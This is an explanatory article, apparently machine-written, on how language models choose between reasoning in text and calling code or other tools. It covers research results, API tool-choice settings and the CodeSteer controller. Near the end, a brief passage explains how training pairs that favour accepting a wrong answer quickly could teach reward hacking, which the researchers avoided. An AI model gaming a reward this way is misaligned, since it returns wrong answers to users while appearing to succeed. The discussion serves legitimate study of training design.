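# How language models decide when to use a code or symbolic tool

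## Text reasoning, code execution and the choice between them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. It can work through a problem by writing out steps until it reaches an answer, which researchers call text reasoning or chain of thought. Most current models can also write a short program or a query, have outside software run it, and continue from the result. The request to the outside software is a tool call. The tool may be a calculator, a logic solver or a code interpreter, which runs code that the model writes (usually Python) and returns the output. A model that can do both faces a routing decision, either once per question or at each step, about whether to work in text or call the tool.

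Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, use "steering" for any attempt to guide a model's choice between code and text reasoning. Elsewhere in AI research, the word often means editing a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Guiding that choice doesn't require such editing, since a sentence in the prompt can do it.

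### One multiplication, done twice

To multiply 4,827 by 3,916 in text, a model would typically split the second number and write out the partial products: 14,481,000 for the 3,000, 4,344,300 for the 900, 48,270 for the 10 and 28,962 for the 6. It would then add them to get 18,902,532. The model predicts every digit of this working, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

With a code interpreter the same question goes like this:

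1. The model writes `print(4827 * 3916)` between markers that the surrounding software recognises as a call.
2. The software halts the model's output and passes the code to Python.
3. Python computes the product and prints 18902532.
4. The software inserts that number into the text, just after the call.
5. The model resumes writing, with the result now part of the text it is continuing.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, describe the same loop of halting, running, inserting and resuming. The model itself executes nothing.

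A model's accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it answers in text or code. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues gave multiplication problems to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It got 38% right when told to answer in text and 100% when told to use code. On questions about dates, it did better in text, with 88% right compared with 64% in code. One of those questions says that Jane quit her job on 20 March 2020 and that 176 days have passed, and asks for the date one year before today. In text, GPT-4o correctly counted forward to 12 September 2020 and then back a year. In one of its code answers, it ignored the 176 days and subtracted 365 days from the date on the computer's clock.

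Running code removes calculation errors, but not mistakes in turning the problem into code. The interpreter doesn't catch these mistakes, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because it executes a program whether or not it represents the problem correctly.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lists three weaknesses of reasoning in text. Models make arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers. Models at the time also could not directly solve complicated expressions such as polynomial equations. Finally, text is poorly suited to repetition. If each addition has a 90% chance of being right, a chain of 50 additions will be right less than 1% of the time, whereas a program can do them all with a short loop. According to *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), text is still better for working out what a question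 means, planning and common sense.

### How code entered reasoning

The work in this subsection used models that current ones have long since surpassed, but later systems still build on its ideas.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, described one of two nearly identical methods proposed by separate groups in November 2022. The researchers showed Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few worked examples whose solutions were small Python programs. Codex then wrote a program for each new question, and Python ran it to produce the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 65.6% with text reasoning to 72.0% with programs. The researchers then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with text reasoning, but only to 61.2%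 with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the written reasoning was almost identical with small and large numbers, so the errors came from the arithmetic rather than the plan.

Chen, Ma and colleagues, also working mainly with Codex, found that having the model write programs instead of reasoning in text raised accuracy by an average of about 12 percentage points across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. They also tried a simpler fix, letting the model reason in text and then correcting its equations with a calculator. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to only 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for full programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the correction step picked equations out of the text.

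In both projects, the people who wrote the prompts had largely decided in advance to send the questions to Python. Toolformer instead trained the model to decide when to call a tool. Schick and colleagues had the 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J insert candidate calls into ordinary web text. They ran every call and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict than they were with no call or with the call but not its result, by at least a set margin. Then they trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in place. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the trained model scored 40.4% with calls allowed and 14.8% with calls switched off. The filter ignored how much computation a call required, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

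Toolformer allowed one tool call per input, while Gou and colleagues' models could make several. Their models wrote a passage of reasoning and then a program, received the output, and reasoned again, for up to three rounds, a pattern now known as tool-integrated reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4 produce about 16,000 solutions in this format and trained smaller open models on them, later adding solutions from those models. A seven-billion-parameter version reached 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 36.8% without the written reasoning between programs. The gap is good evidence that written reasoning and code do different jobs within a single answer.

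### When a call pays

The basic decision rule is to call the tool when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the call costs. Write *p*(text) for the chance of a right answer in text, *p*(code) for the chance with the tool, *V* for the value of a right answer and *c* for the extra cost of the call. The rule is then:

call if *V* × (*p*(code) − *p*(text)) > *c*

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a call costs 0.10. The accuracies below are invented.

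| Question | Right in text | Right with code | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 40% | 95% | 0.55 | +0.45 |

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 70 easy and 30 hard, and scores one point for each right answer, minus 0.1 points for each tool call. If it never calls the tool, it gets 80.6 right on average, with no deduction. If it always calls the tool, it gets 97.8 right and loses 10 points, for a net score of 87.8. If it calls the tool only on the hard questions, it gets 97.1 right and loses 3 points, for a net score of 94.1. Compared with always calling, the selective approach makes 70 fewer calls and gets 0.7 fewer answers right on average.

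Those 70 calls are tool overuse, which means calling a tool when the model would have been right anyway or when the tool cannot help. Tool underuse is the opposite mistake, answering in text when a call would have corrected the answer. Here a needless call loses 0.09 and a missed one loses 0.45, so a system unsure whether a question is hard should call whenever it puts the chance that it is above one in six. The threshold rises if calls carry a larger penalty or the tool helps less. Where code lowers accuracy, as on GPT-4o's date questions, a call is not justified even if it carries no penalty.

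Schick and colleagues found that additional tool calls helped less as Toolformer made more of them. They varied how readily it made calls on a test of factual statements, where its main tool was a question-answering system. Its score rose from 34.9% with no calls to 47.8% when it made calls on 40.3% of the statements, and to 52.9% when it made them on 82.8%. Going on to 98.1% added only another 0.6 points, which may not justify the extra calls if they take much time or compute.

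The rule depends on two probabilities that are unknown when the system decides, so the system has to estimate them or learn to act as if it had. Later work separates the estimate into need (whether the model would fail without the tool) and utility (what the tool would change).

### What a call costs

Studies measure resource use in calls, tokens, seconds or money. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act over many steps, defines total cost as a price per token times the number of tokens, plus the costs of tools, memory and retries where these occur. These terms must be in the same unit to be added, and differences in units cause most of the difficulty in comparing studies.

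The multiplication above, for example, takes one call and perhaps twenty tokens in code, but no calls and perhaps a hundred tokens in text. Which is faster depends on how quickly the interpreter starts. Calls also vary in length, since a one-line product and a thirty-second search each count as one. Token prices differ between models and change over time, and running time depends on hardware. Tool results also add to the text that the model must process at later steps, so a long output can cost more than the call that produced it.

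Halving the number of calls is not equivalent to halving the number of tokens, and there is no general way to convert one saving into the other. Yang and colleagues propose comparing methods fairly by either their accuracy at a fixed resource budget or their resource use at similar accuracy. Both comparisons still require a common unit and, ideally, the same model on the same machine.

### Places to put the decision

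The easiest way to influence the choice between text and code is through the prompt. An instruction to use code, or a description of when code helps, changes the model's behaviour without any training. A controller, which is a separate component and often a smaller model, can also make or influence the choice after processing the question or a draft answer. Training can instead build the choice into the answering model, so that it starts a tool call or continues in text without outside direction. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, can predict whether a call is likely to help, and software can act on that prediction.

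In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of how systems use a model's uncertainty, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between triggering tool calls by rule and training the model to decide. A rule that triggers a call when measured uncertainty passes a threshold is simple but brittle. Training takes more resources but adapts better to its domain. They add that most methods of either kind only address whether to call a tool, not what to do when the tool's output is wrong.

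A model can also make the decision once per question or at each step. A single decision takes little computation and is easy to evaluate, since one can run both modes and compare the answers. But it commits the whole answer to one mode, which suits a pure multiplication better than a problem that needs careful reading followed by heavy arithmetic. Deciding at each step lets the model mix the two modes. In Gou and colleagues' procedure, the model writes a passage of reasoning and then either gives its final answer or writes another program. This gives the model more chances to choose badly and makes it harder to tell which of several calls led to the right answer.

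### Four training methods

Much of the research trains the decision into a model, and four methods recur.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to imitate example outputs by making each token of the examples more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models after their initial training on raw text, describes SFT as the stage that teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GPT-4's solutions, training them to produce the reasoning and the programs but not the interpreter's outputs. A model trained this way also copies the examples' pattern of tool calls, which is a weakness for routing because a stronger model's pattern may not suit a weaker one.

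Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to an established method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes that method, which trains a separate reward model on human comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. For each output, DPO computes the log of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before DPO training. Training increases this log ratio for the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For routing, the pair might be a text answer and a code answer to the same question.

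In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this well because software can check the final answer. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether that answer is correct.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is the RL method that appears most often in this field. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies a version to tool-integrated mathematics, with a rule-based checker supplying the reward. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt receives a score relative to the group:

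score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the right attempts used code and the wrong ones did not, training makes the model more likely to use code on similar questions.

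The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* suggest that RL made the model produce good answers it was already capable of more often, without adding new ones. The majority answer among many samples was right more often after RL, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not rise. That result comes from one seven-billion-parameter model in 2024. The arithmetic of GRPO points to a related problem for routing, because it scores each attempt against the group's average reward. If every attempt in a group uses text, the scores contain no comparison with code. On an easy question, where text and code both succeed, every attempt gets the same reward and scores zero, so an outcome-only reward does not train the model to drop a needless call.

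## Leaving the choice to prompts and built-in code interpreters

Developers can leave the routing decision to the model by giving it an interpreter and perhaps a sentence of advice. In October 2024, Chen and colleagues, whose GPT-4o results on multiplication and dates showed how much this decision can matter, tested how well six models made it. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, defined the problem for much of the work that followed. Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores are out of date, but some of the mistakes the paper describes can occur in any system that can run code.

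### Seven existing methods

The researchers chose 14 tasks that a program can solve in principle, though some of the programs are hard to write. The tasks covered arithmetic, competition mathematics, logic puzzles, counting letters in words and planning for robots. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. O1-preview attempted only five tasks, ones on which it still did poorly.

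Seven existing ways of steering served as baselines:

- the question alone
- the question with an instruction to use text
- the question with an instruction to use code
- an instruction to reason in text first and then write code
- a long prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building systems of several cooperating models, placed next to the question
- the same AutoGen prompt as a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message
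- OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a product feature that lets a model run code while it answers, with no further instruction

Without Code Interpreter, the models could not run code themselves. The researchers extracted any program from the answer and ran it, counting it as a failure if the run took more than 30 seconds.

No single method was best on every task for any model. When told to use code, GPT-4o scored 100% on letter counting, compared with 24% when given only the question. The same instruction cut its score from 69% to 30% on BoxLift, a puzzle about assigning lifters to heavy boxes in as few steps as possible.

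To average across tasks, the researchers divided each score by the best score the same model reached on that task with any method. A system that always picked the best method would therefore score 100. GPT-4o averaged 80.6 with the question alone, 79.9 with text only and 80.3 with code only. Using only text or only code on every task didn't improve its average, while picking the best method for each task would have added almost 20 points. Because each model is scored against its own best results, these averages can't show which model is better.

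### The middle of the range

When Code Interpreter was switched on and the prompt gave no instruction about using it, GPT-4o's choice between text and code depended on the size of the numbers. It correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code. For numbers in between, it sometimes worked in text and made mistakes.

On the main multiplication test, GPT-4o wrote code for 77% of the problems and got all of them right. It answered the other 23% in text and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its overall accuracy was 84%, and all of its errors were on problems where it didn't use code. Adding the sentence "Use code to answer the following question" to the prompt raised accuracy to 100%.

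Chen and colleagues attribute the missed calls to overconfidence. On this account, GPT-4o did respond to difficulty, as a good routing rule requires, but acted as if it were more likely to answer correctly in text than it was. They inferred this from the model's behaviour and did not measure its confidence. A habit, learned in training, of answering mid-sized sums in text would explain the results equally well.

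### Weaker models with higher scores

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, both less capable than GPT-4o, wrote code for every problem in the same multiplication test and got them all right. The gap was much larger in Game 24, where the task is to make 24 from a set of whole numbers using ordinary arithmetic.

| Model with Code Interpreter | Multiplication | Game 24 | Used code in Game 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
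| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 92% | always |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 62% | always |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 18% | never |

Inverse scaling means that results get worse as models get larger or more capable. Here it happened mostly because GPT-4o did not always choose to use code, even though its score with the extra instruction shows that it could multiply perfectly that way. In further tests, it began using code for Game 24 only when the puzzles became extremely complex.

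The effect was also narrow. On each of the other 12 tasks, GPT-4o with Code Interpreter beat GPT-3.5 with Code Interpreter, often by a wide margin (76% to 25% on dates, for example). The study shows that a model's skill at solving problems in text can lower its accuracy when code is much more reliable and the model chooses which to use, but not that more capable models are generally worse with tools.

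### Programs that only record a guess

Requiring code every time failed badly in Game 24, though it seems an obvious remedy if GPT-4o lost points by avoiding code. When told to use code, without Code Interpreter, GPT-4o solved 5% of the puzzles, GPT-4o-mini 9% and GPT-3.5 12%. In plain text, GPT-4o solved 23% and GPT-4o-mini 16%.

Two programs that the paper prints side by side, both for the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, show the reason. GPT-3.5's program searches through the possible orders of the numbers and combinations of operators, evaluating each expression to find one that equals 24. Four numbers allow at most 7,680 arrangements of order, operators and brackets, which a computer can check almost instantly.

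GPT-4o-mini's program evaluates guesses instead of searching for a solution. The model first guesses, in a comment, that (6 × 4) − (12 − 1) makes 24, then writes code to evaluate that one expression, which comes to 13. Its next guess, (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, comes to 25. A search would easily have found a correct answer, (6 − 4) × 12 × 1. The interpreter showed that the guesses were wrong, but the model was still working out the solution in text. The paper calls such programs text-like code.

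Telling a model to use code could even make its program worse. In a Game 24 puzzle with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, GPT-3.5 wrote a proper search when it wasn't told to use code. With the instruction, it tried a few combinations by hand, settled on (6 − 1) × (4 − 3), which equals 5 rather than 24, and wrote a program that printed this as its answer. Adding the instruction to Code Interpreter cut GPT-3.5's Game 24 accuracy from 92% to 6%, but raised GPT-4o's from 18% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62% to 83%. The paper does not establish why the effects differed so much.

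*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (June 2026) helps explain why text-like code adds so little. It compares three ways to reach an answer: reasoning in natural language, writing code and having a language model simulate it, and writing code and running it. The second separates the benefit of writing in code from the benefit of executing it. Most of the gain came from execution. Running the program won in about 33% of cases, and simulating it won in under 2%. A program that evaluates one guess leaves the interpreter almost nothing to compute, so it misses most of this benefit. The main experiments do not fully cover frontier reasoning models, though smaller tests on some of them gave broadly similar results.

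Requiring models to write code caused other problems besides text-like code. Some tasks need programs with many parts, such as constraint checks and move simulations, and the models of 2024 often got these programs wrong. In one BoxLift example, GPT-4o's program got stuck in an infinite loop, while its text answer was partly correct. Chen and colleagues also argue that the code format narrows the model's reasoning on some questions, such as those about dates.

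O1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, did better under the instruction. Its Game 24 score rose from 78% to 82%, and code only was its best method overall, averaging 93.3 compared with 88.2 for the question alone. With only five tasks, this is weak evidence that better models lose less from a blanket instruction to use code.

### One prompt in two places

The AutoGen prompt lets the model choose between code and language but gives it written guidance. It asks the model to use both its "coding and language skills", to write code when it needs to collect information or carry out a task, and to make clear which steps use code and which use language. It also tells the model to check results, fix errors and try another approach if the first one fails.

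The placement of this text mattered much more than its wording. The figures below show the share of answers that contained code.

| Model | Question alone | AutoGen as system prompt | AutoGen beside the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 6.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 61.4% |

The text had almost no effect on whether models used code when it was given as a system prompt. When it was placed beside the question, most answers used code, and GPT-4o scored 88% on Game 24, its best result with any method. Paraphrasing the text or replacing it with a prompt from another framework, CAMEL, changed the average scores by only a few points.

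However, writing code more often did not reliably produce more correct answers. With the AutoGen prompt placed beside the question, GPT-4o-mini wrote code for 98% of the multiplication problems and got all of those wrong, yet it solved every problem when simply told to use code. The problem seems to be how the programs returned their results rather than the arithmetic, but the paper gives no explanation. Anyone who uses a prompt to control when a model writes code therefore has to test that prompt with the specific model and in the specific position.

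### Three proposed methods and their costs

Chen and colleagues proposed three methods of their own. One, Code Interpreter+, simply adds the instruction to use code to OpenAI's Code Interpreter.

One method has the model answer each question once in text and once in code, instead of choosing between them in advance. The researchers run the code, then give the same model the question, both answers and the program's output. The model either picks one of the answers or writes a new one.

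In the last method, the model rates, from 0 to 10, how confident it is of solving the problem in code and in text. It then uses the approach with the higher score, or starts with text if the scores are close.

In a separate test, the researchers ran whatever code the model had written, returned the output and let the model revise its answer over several turns. The table gives the average score and cost per question.

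| Method | Models tested | Score | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 6 | 72.8 | 575 | 7.6 |
| Text only | 6 | 73.9 | 1,016 | 11.7 |
| Code only | 6 | 77.2 | 683 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, then code | 6 | 77.1 | 916 | 9.0 |
| AutoGen beside the question | 6 | 74.8 | 1,191 | 11.5 |
| AutoGen as system prompt | 5 | 67.7 | 581 | 8.0 |
| Code Interpreter | 3 | 76.3 | 1,045 | 19.3 |
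| Code Interpreter+ | 3 | 74.5 | 1,422 | 24.3 |
| Code and text combined | 6 | 79.5 | 3,680 | 17.4 |
| Self-rated confidence | 6 | 69.4 | 1,408 | 10.0 |

Combining both answers gave the highest average, 2.3 points above code only, but used 5.4 times as many tokens and took 1.7 times as long. Only OpenAI's three GPT models could use Code Interpreter, so a fair comparison with it must be limited to those models. On them, the combined method averaged 79.0, Code Interpreter 76.3 and code only 75.3.

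The combined method also just postpones the routing decision, since the model must still choose between the code answer and the text answer. GPT-3.5 chose poorly, solving every multiplication problem with code only but only 26% when it had both answers. For o1-preview, the combined method scored 90.2, three points below code only.

Prompting models to rate their own confidence produced lower scores on average than asking the question with no guidance. Scores varied widely between models, from 86.9 for GPT-4o, that model's second-best result, to 49.0 for Mixtral. After rating itself on multiplication problems, GPT-4o-mini answered about two-thirds of them in text and got most of those wrong. If models fail to call the tool because they assess themselves poorly, asking them to assess themselves is unlikely to fix the problem. The prompt also favored text in close cases, which probably made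 it worse.

Refinement helped only methods that already produced a lot of code. A second turn raised the code-only average from 77.2 to 78.6, using 1,275 tokens and 23.0 seconds, but lowered the text-only average from 73.9 to 70.1. An interpreter gives the model new information to revise with, which it doesn't get from rereading its own text. On these figures, the code-only method with a second turn comes within a point of the combined method with about a third of the tokens, but takes longer. The paper plots refinement only for the three GPT models, so the averages for one and two turns may not cover the same set of models.

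### Settings in current interfaces

Besides rewording a prompt, developers in 2026 can send a hosted model a list of tools and a setting that allows, requires or forbids calls to them. OpenAI's *Function calling*, Anthropic's *Define tools* and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describe similar options under different names.

| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
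| The model chooses | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` or `VALIDATED` |
| The model must call some tool | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| The model must call a particular tool | forced function | `tool` | `ANY` with one permitted function |
| The model may not call tools | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

Google's `VALIDATED` mode lets the model choose whether to call a tool but ensures that any call follows the format the developer specified. OpenAI and Google also let developers restrict a request to some of the listed tools.

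Anthropic's newest models no longer let developers force a tool call. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that both models return an error if a request tries to force one, and the same restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Developers who want these models to use a code tool are advised to leave the tool-choice setting on `auto` and name the tool in the prompt.

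Anthropic models that accept a forced call skip thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its visible response, and begin with the call. With a code interpreter, they therefore write the program without planning it first. Anthropic says its testing suggests that omitting an explanation before the call should not reduce performance, but it advises using `auto` and an instruction if the model should think first. In the 2024 study, reasoning before code made no difference to the average score across six models, but it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 74.7 to 81.0.

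Instructions still matter where developers can force a tool call. OpenAI advises developers to explain in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. The AutoGen prompt was also placed in the system prompt, where it had little effect on OpenAI's 2024 models. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* says the most explicit way to invoke the interpreter is to ask for "the python tool", because that is the model's name for it. Anthropic calls detailed tool descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. OpenAI bills such descriptions as input tokens whether or not the model makes a call.

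A setting that requires a tool call solves the routing problem only when the developer already knows that the queries need the tool, as in an application that only does arithmetic. If an application receives both multiplication and date questions, someone or something must still sort them before choosing the setting. The setting also doesn't control the quality of the code. For example, a program that evaluates a single wrong guess at a Game 24 puzzle still meets the requirement.

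The model may also ignore a correct result from the tool. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examines cases where a model's written reasoning contradicts its tool's output. In one type of failure, called "Tool Ignored", the tool is right but the model keeps its own wrong answer. Such failures accounted for at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four datasets. Forcing more tool calls would not fix these errors, and telling the model to always trust the tool would create others, because the program can be wrong.

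### Evidence from 2026

Recent models seem to choose code more sensibly than GPT-4o did, although no 2026 experiment repeats the 2024 comparison on current models. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests models acting over many steps in realistic product settings, includes a version that lets them write code to make several tool calls at once. Models consistently used this option on the most demanding tasks, where it improved results and shortened the interaction. They didn't use it on relatively easy tasks that needed few calls.

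On those easy tasks, the models scored nearly the same with or without the code option. This is only weak evidence of good judgement, because they ran no code in either version. Similar scores were therefore expected, and they don't show how much code would have helped. Still, the overall pattern is the opposite of GPT-4o's in Game 24, where it avoided code no matter how often its text answers failed.

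*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of 100 research-level mathematics questions, shows how much a strong model can still depend on an interpreter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search but no code, and 90 with code and a higher effort setting. Without an interpreter, it often used up its token budget on repeated searches and gave no answer to 16 questions. Because the effort setting also changed, the 22 extra solutions can't all be attributed to code. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether models underuse an interpreter, because the model didn't have one in the weaker run. A more relevant observation in the paper is that newer models balanced code, search and reasoning much better than those in its first round.

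Models still misjudge when to call a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *To Call or Not to Call* across seven models and two tools, web search and a calculator. In one test, models could search the web while describing entities mentioned in real chat logs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85 out of 1, the same as it scored without searching. With the best choices in hindsight, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched nearly that often, which suggests that it often picked the wrong entities. The hindsight score is an upper limit that no real system could count on reaching. The test also covered only search, so it does not show whether GPT-5.5 underuses code.

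Among the smaller models that Wu and colleagues tested the same way, Mistral Small 3.1 never searched, although searching would have helped with about half the entities. Llama 3.2 always searched, although searching helped with only 57% of them. A general instruction to use tools more, or less, is poorly suited to correcting both searching too little and searching too much. In other experiments in 2026, prompts discouraging tool calls reduced both necessary and unnecessary calls.

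## CodeSteer, a small model that guides a large one

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to guide GPT-4o. The small model, built from Meta's open eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and GPT-4o's latest answer before recommending text or code, whereas a fixed instruction in a prompt is the same for every question. Yongchao Chen, who led the work, also led the 2024 study that found GPT-4o chose badly between text and code.

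The controller is far less capable than GPT-4o and doesn't solve the questions itself. In a news item from MIT (2025), Chen compared it to a trainer who may not be as good as a star athlete but can still make helpful suggestions. On the researchers' own benchmark, the controller's guidance raised GPT-4o's average score from 53.3 to 86.4. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, scored 82.7, but it had no code tool, and much of GPT-4o's gain came simply from using code more.

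### Up to five rounds of advice

Each question goes through the following loop:

1. The controller reads the question, chooses text or code, and writes a prompt telling GPT-4o how to proceed.
2. GPT-4o writes a complete answer. If the answer contains a program, the system runs it for up to 30 seconds.
3. Two automatic checkers examine the answer and return comments.
4. The controller reads the answer, the comments and the earlier rounds. It then accepts the answer or writes new guidance, which sends the process back to step 2.

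After five rounds the system returns the latest answer, whether or not the controller has accepted it.

On the Game 24 puzzle with the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o-mini wrote a program that only evaluated its own guesses. In such a case, the controller might recommend code, receive checker results showing that the program tests one expression and that the result isn't 24, and then prompt the large model for a program that searches every arrangement. In the box-lifting puzzle BoxLift, the controller can also switch from recommending code to recommending text after several programs have failed.

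GPT-4o gives a full answer in every round, so the controller can correct a bad first choice between text and code in a later round, provided it detects that the answer is wrong.

### Checking the program and the answer

Chen and colleagues added a symbolic checker to catch text-like code, meaning programs that record a guess instead of computing an answer. The checker is a short script that doesn't use a language model. It parses the Python program and looks for loops, arithmetic, the standard library module for generating permutations and combinations, and operations that build or evaluate expressions as strings. It returns a summary and a complexity score. If the score is below 2, it also warns that the code may not be complex enough for the task.

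These features are only a rough guide to whether a program does useful work. The right program for a multiplication problem is a single multiplication, with no loop or search. The script also counts Python's formatted strings as a sign of symbolic computing, even if the program only uses one to print a guess. The score is therefore only advisory, and the controller can accept a program that triggers the warning.

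The self-answer checker sends the question and the latest answer back to GPT-4o, prompting it to write a program that tests whether the answer meets every condition. The system runs this program and returns the result to the controller, either confirming that the answer is correct or identifying the condition it breaks.

Checking an answer with a program should work best when the answer is easier to check than to find. A short program can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid repeats no number in any row, column or box. But on a date question, the program would have to work out the date again, and GPT-4o could misread the question the same way both times.

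### Imitating successful runs

The researchers first trained the controller by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To produce examples, they had GPT-4o play both the controller and the answering model on 28 types of task. The controller's prompts included hints about the tasks. Some versions let GPT-4o choose freely between text and code, while others forced it to switch partway through. The researchers kept about 12,000 runs, or trajectories, that ended in a correct answer.

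Imitating whole runs causes a problem in the early rounds. Suppose two runs on the same kind of question both succeed:

- code, then accept
- text, then code, then accept

The shorter run trains the controller to start with code, while the longer one trains it to start with text. Their gradients, the directions in which each example adjusts the model's parameters, partly cancel in the first round. The controller doesn't learn that starting with code would have saved a round.

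To fix this, the researchers doubled the weight of the last two rounds in every run. The shorter run has only two rounds, "code" and "accept", so its opening choice counts twice. The longer run opens with "text", which comes before its last two rounds and so counts once. Across the two runs, opening with code now has twice the weight of opening with text.

This weighting favours advice given shortly before success. That is sensible if earlier rounds contributed nothing, but sometimes they help. Chen and colleagues describe path-planning questions where a partly correct route, worked out in text, gave a later program a smaller space to search. Doubling the weight of the last two rounds gives such a first step less credit.

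### Ranking advice with a tree

Some successful runs still waste rounds, so the researchers added a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the controller on pairs of better and worse advice. They built these pairs from trees of guidance. At each point in a tree, they sampled two or three pieces of advice, let GPT-4o respond to each, and branched from its answers. To vary the advice, they sampled with high randomness from three versions of the SFT controller saved at different points in training.

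Each piece of advice is a node in the tree, with a score that depends on how the run ends:

- 15 − *i* if the run ends at that node, in round *i*, with a correct answer
- −*i* if the run ends at that node, in round *i*, with a wrong answer
- the average score of the node's children if the run continues

A correct answer is therefore worth 15 points, and each round loses one. Another round raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than one in fifteen, or about 7 percentage points. The deduction is the same whether a round takes ten seconds or a minute.

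Here is a small invented tree for one Game 24 puzzle:

| Round | Previous advice | New advice | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Use text | continues | −3.5 |
| 2 | Use text | Accept | wrong | −2 |
| 2 | Use text | Try text again | every path ends wrong in round 5 | −5 |
| 1 | none | Use code | continues | 4.75 |
| 2 | Use code | Accept | wrong | −2 |
| 2 | Use code | Search every arrangement | continues | 11.5 |
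| 3 | Search every arrangement | Accept | correct | 12 |
| 3 | Search every arrangement | Check once more | correct, accepted in round 4 | 11 |

The scores pass upwards from the ends of the tree. "Search every arrangement" gets the average of 12 and 11, which is 11.5. "Use code" gets the average of 11.5 and −2, which is 4.75. "Use text" gets the average of −2 and −5, which is −3.5.

The researchers compared pieces of advice only if they were given at the same point in a run. They kept a pair if the scores differed by more than 2 and at least one score was positive. This tree yields two such pairs. In the first, "use code" scores 4.75 and "use text" scores −3.5. In the second, asking for a search scores 11.5 and accepting the wrong program's answer scores −2. Accepting the correct answer scores only one point more than checking it again, so the rule excludes that pair.

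Accepting the wrong text answer also scores higher (−2) than trying text again (−5). The gap is wide enough to qualify as a training pair, but the researchers excluded such pairs because both scores are negative. Training on them would have taught the controller to return wrong answers quickly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted.

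Because scores are averaged over sampled follow-ups, the value of an opening move depends partly on how well the half-trained controller handled the later rounds. In this tree, "use code" scores only 4.75 because half of the follow-ups accepted a wrong answer, a mistake that a better controller would avoid. The filtered trees supplied about 5,500 pairs.

### SymBench

To test the system, the researchers built SymBench, a benchmark of 37 tasks such as Sudoku, counting letters, transforming strings by rule and planning moves for robots. They took 14 tasks from the 2024 study and 23 from another collection, LogicGame, and wrote programs that generate new questions at adjustable difficulty. They trained the controller on 28 of the tasks, using questions that were not in the test, and kept the other nine out of training. Each task had 100 test questions.

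The researchers selected tasks that were still hard for GPT-4o, which left plenty of room for improvement. Some of the nine unseen tasks also resemble training tasks. One, like Game 24, asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, but it fixes the order of the numbers. Good results on the unseen tasks therefore show that the training carries over to related puzzles, but are weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

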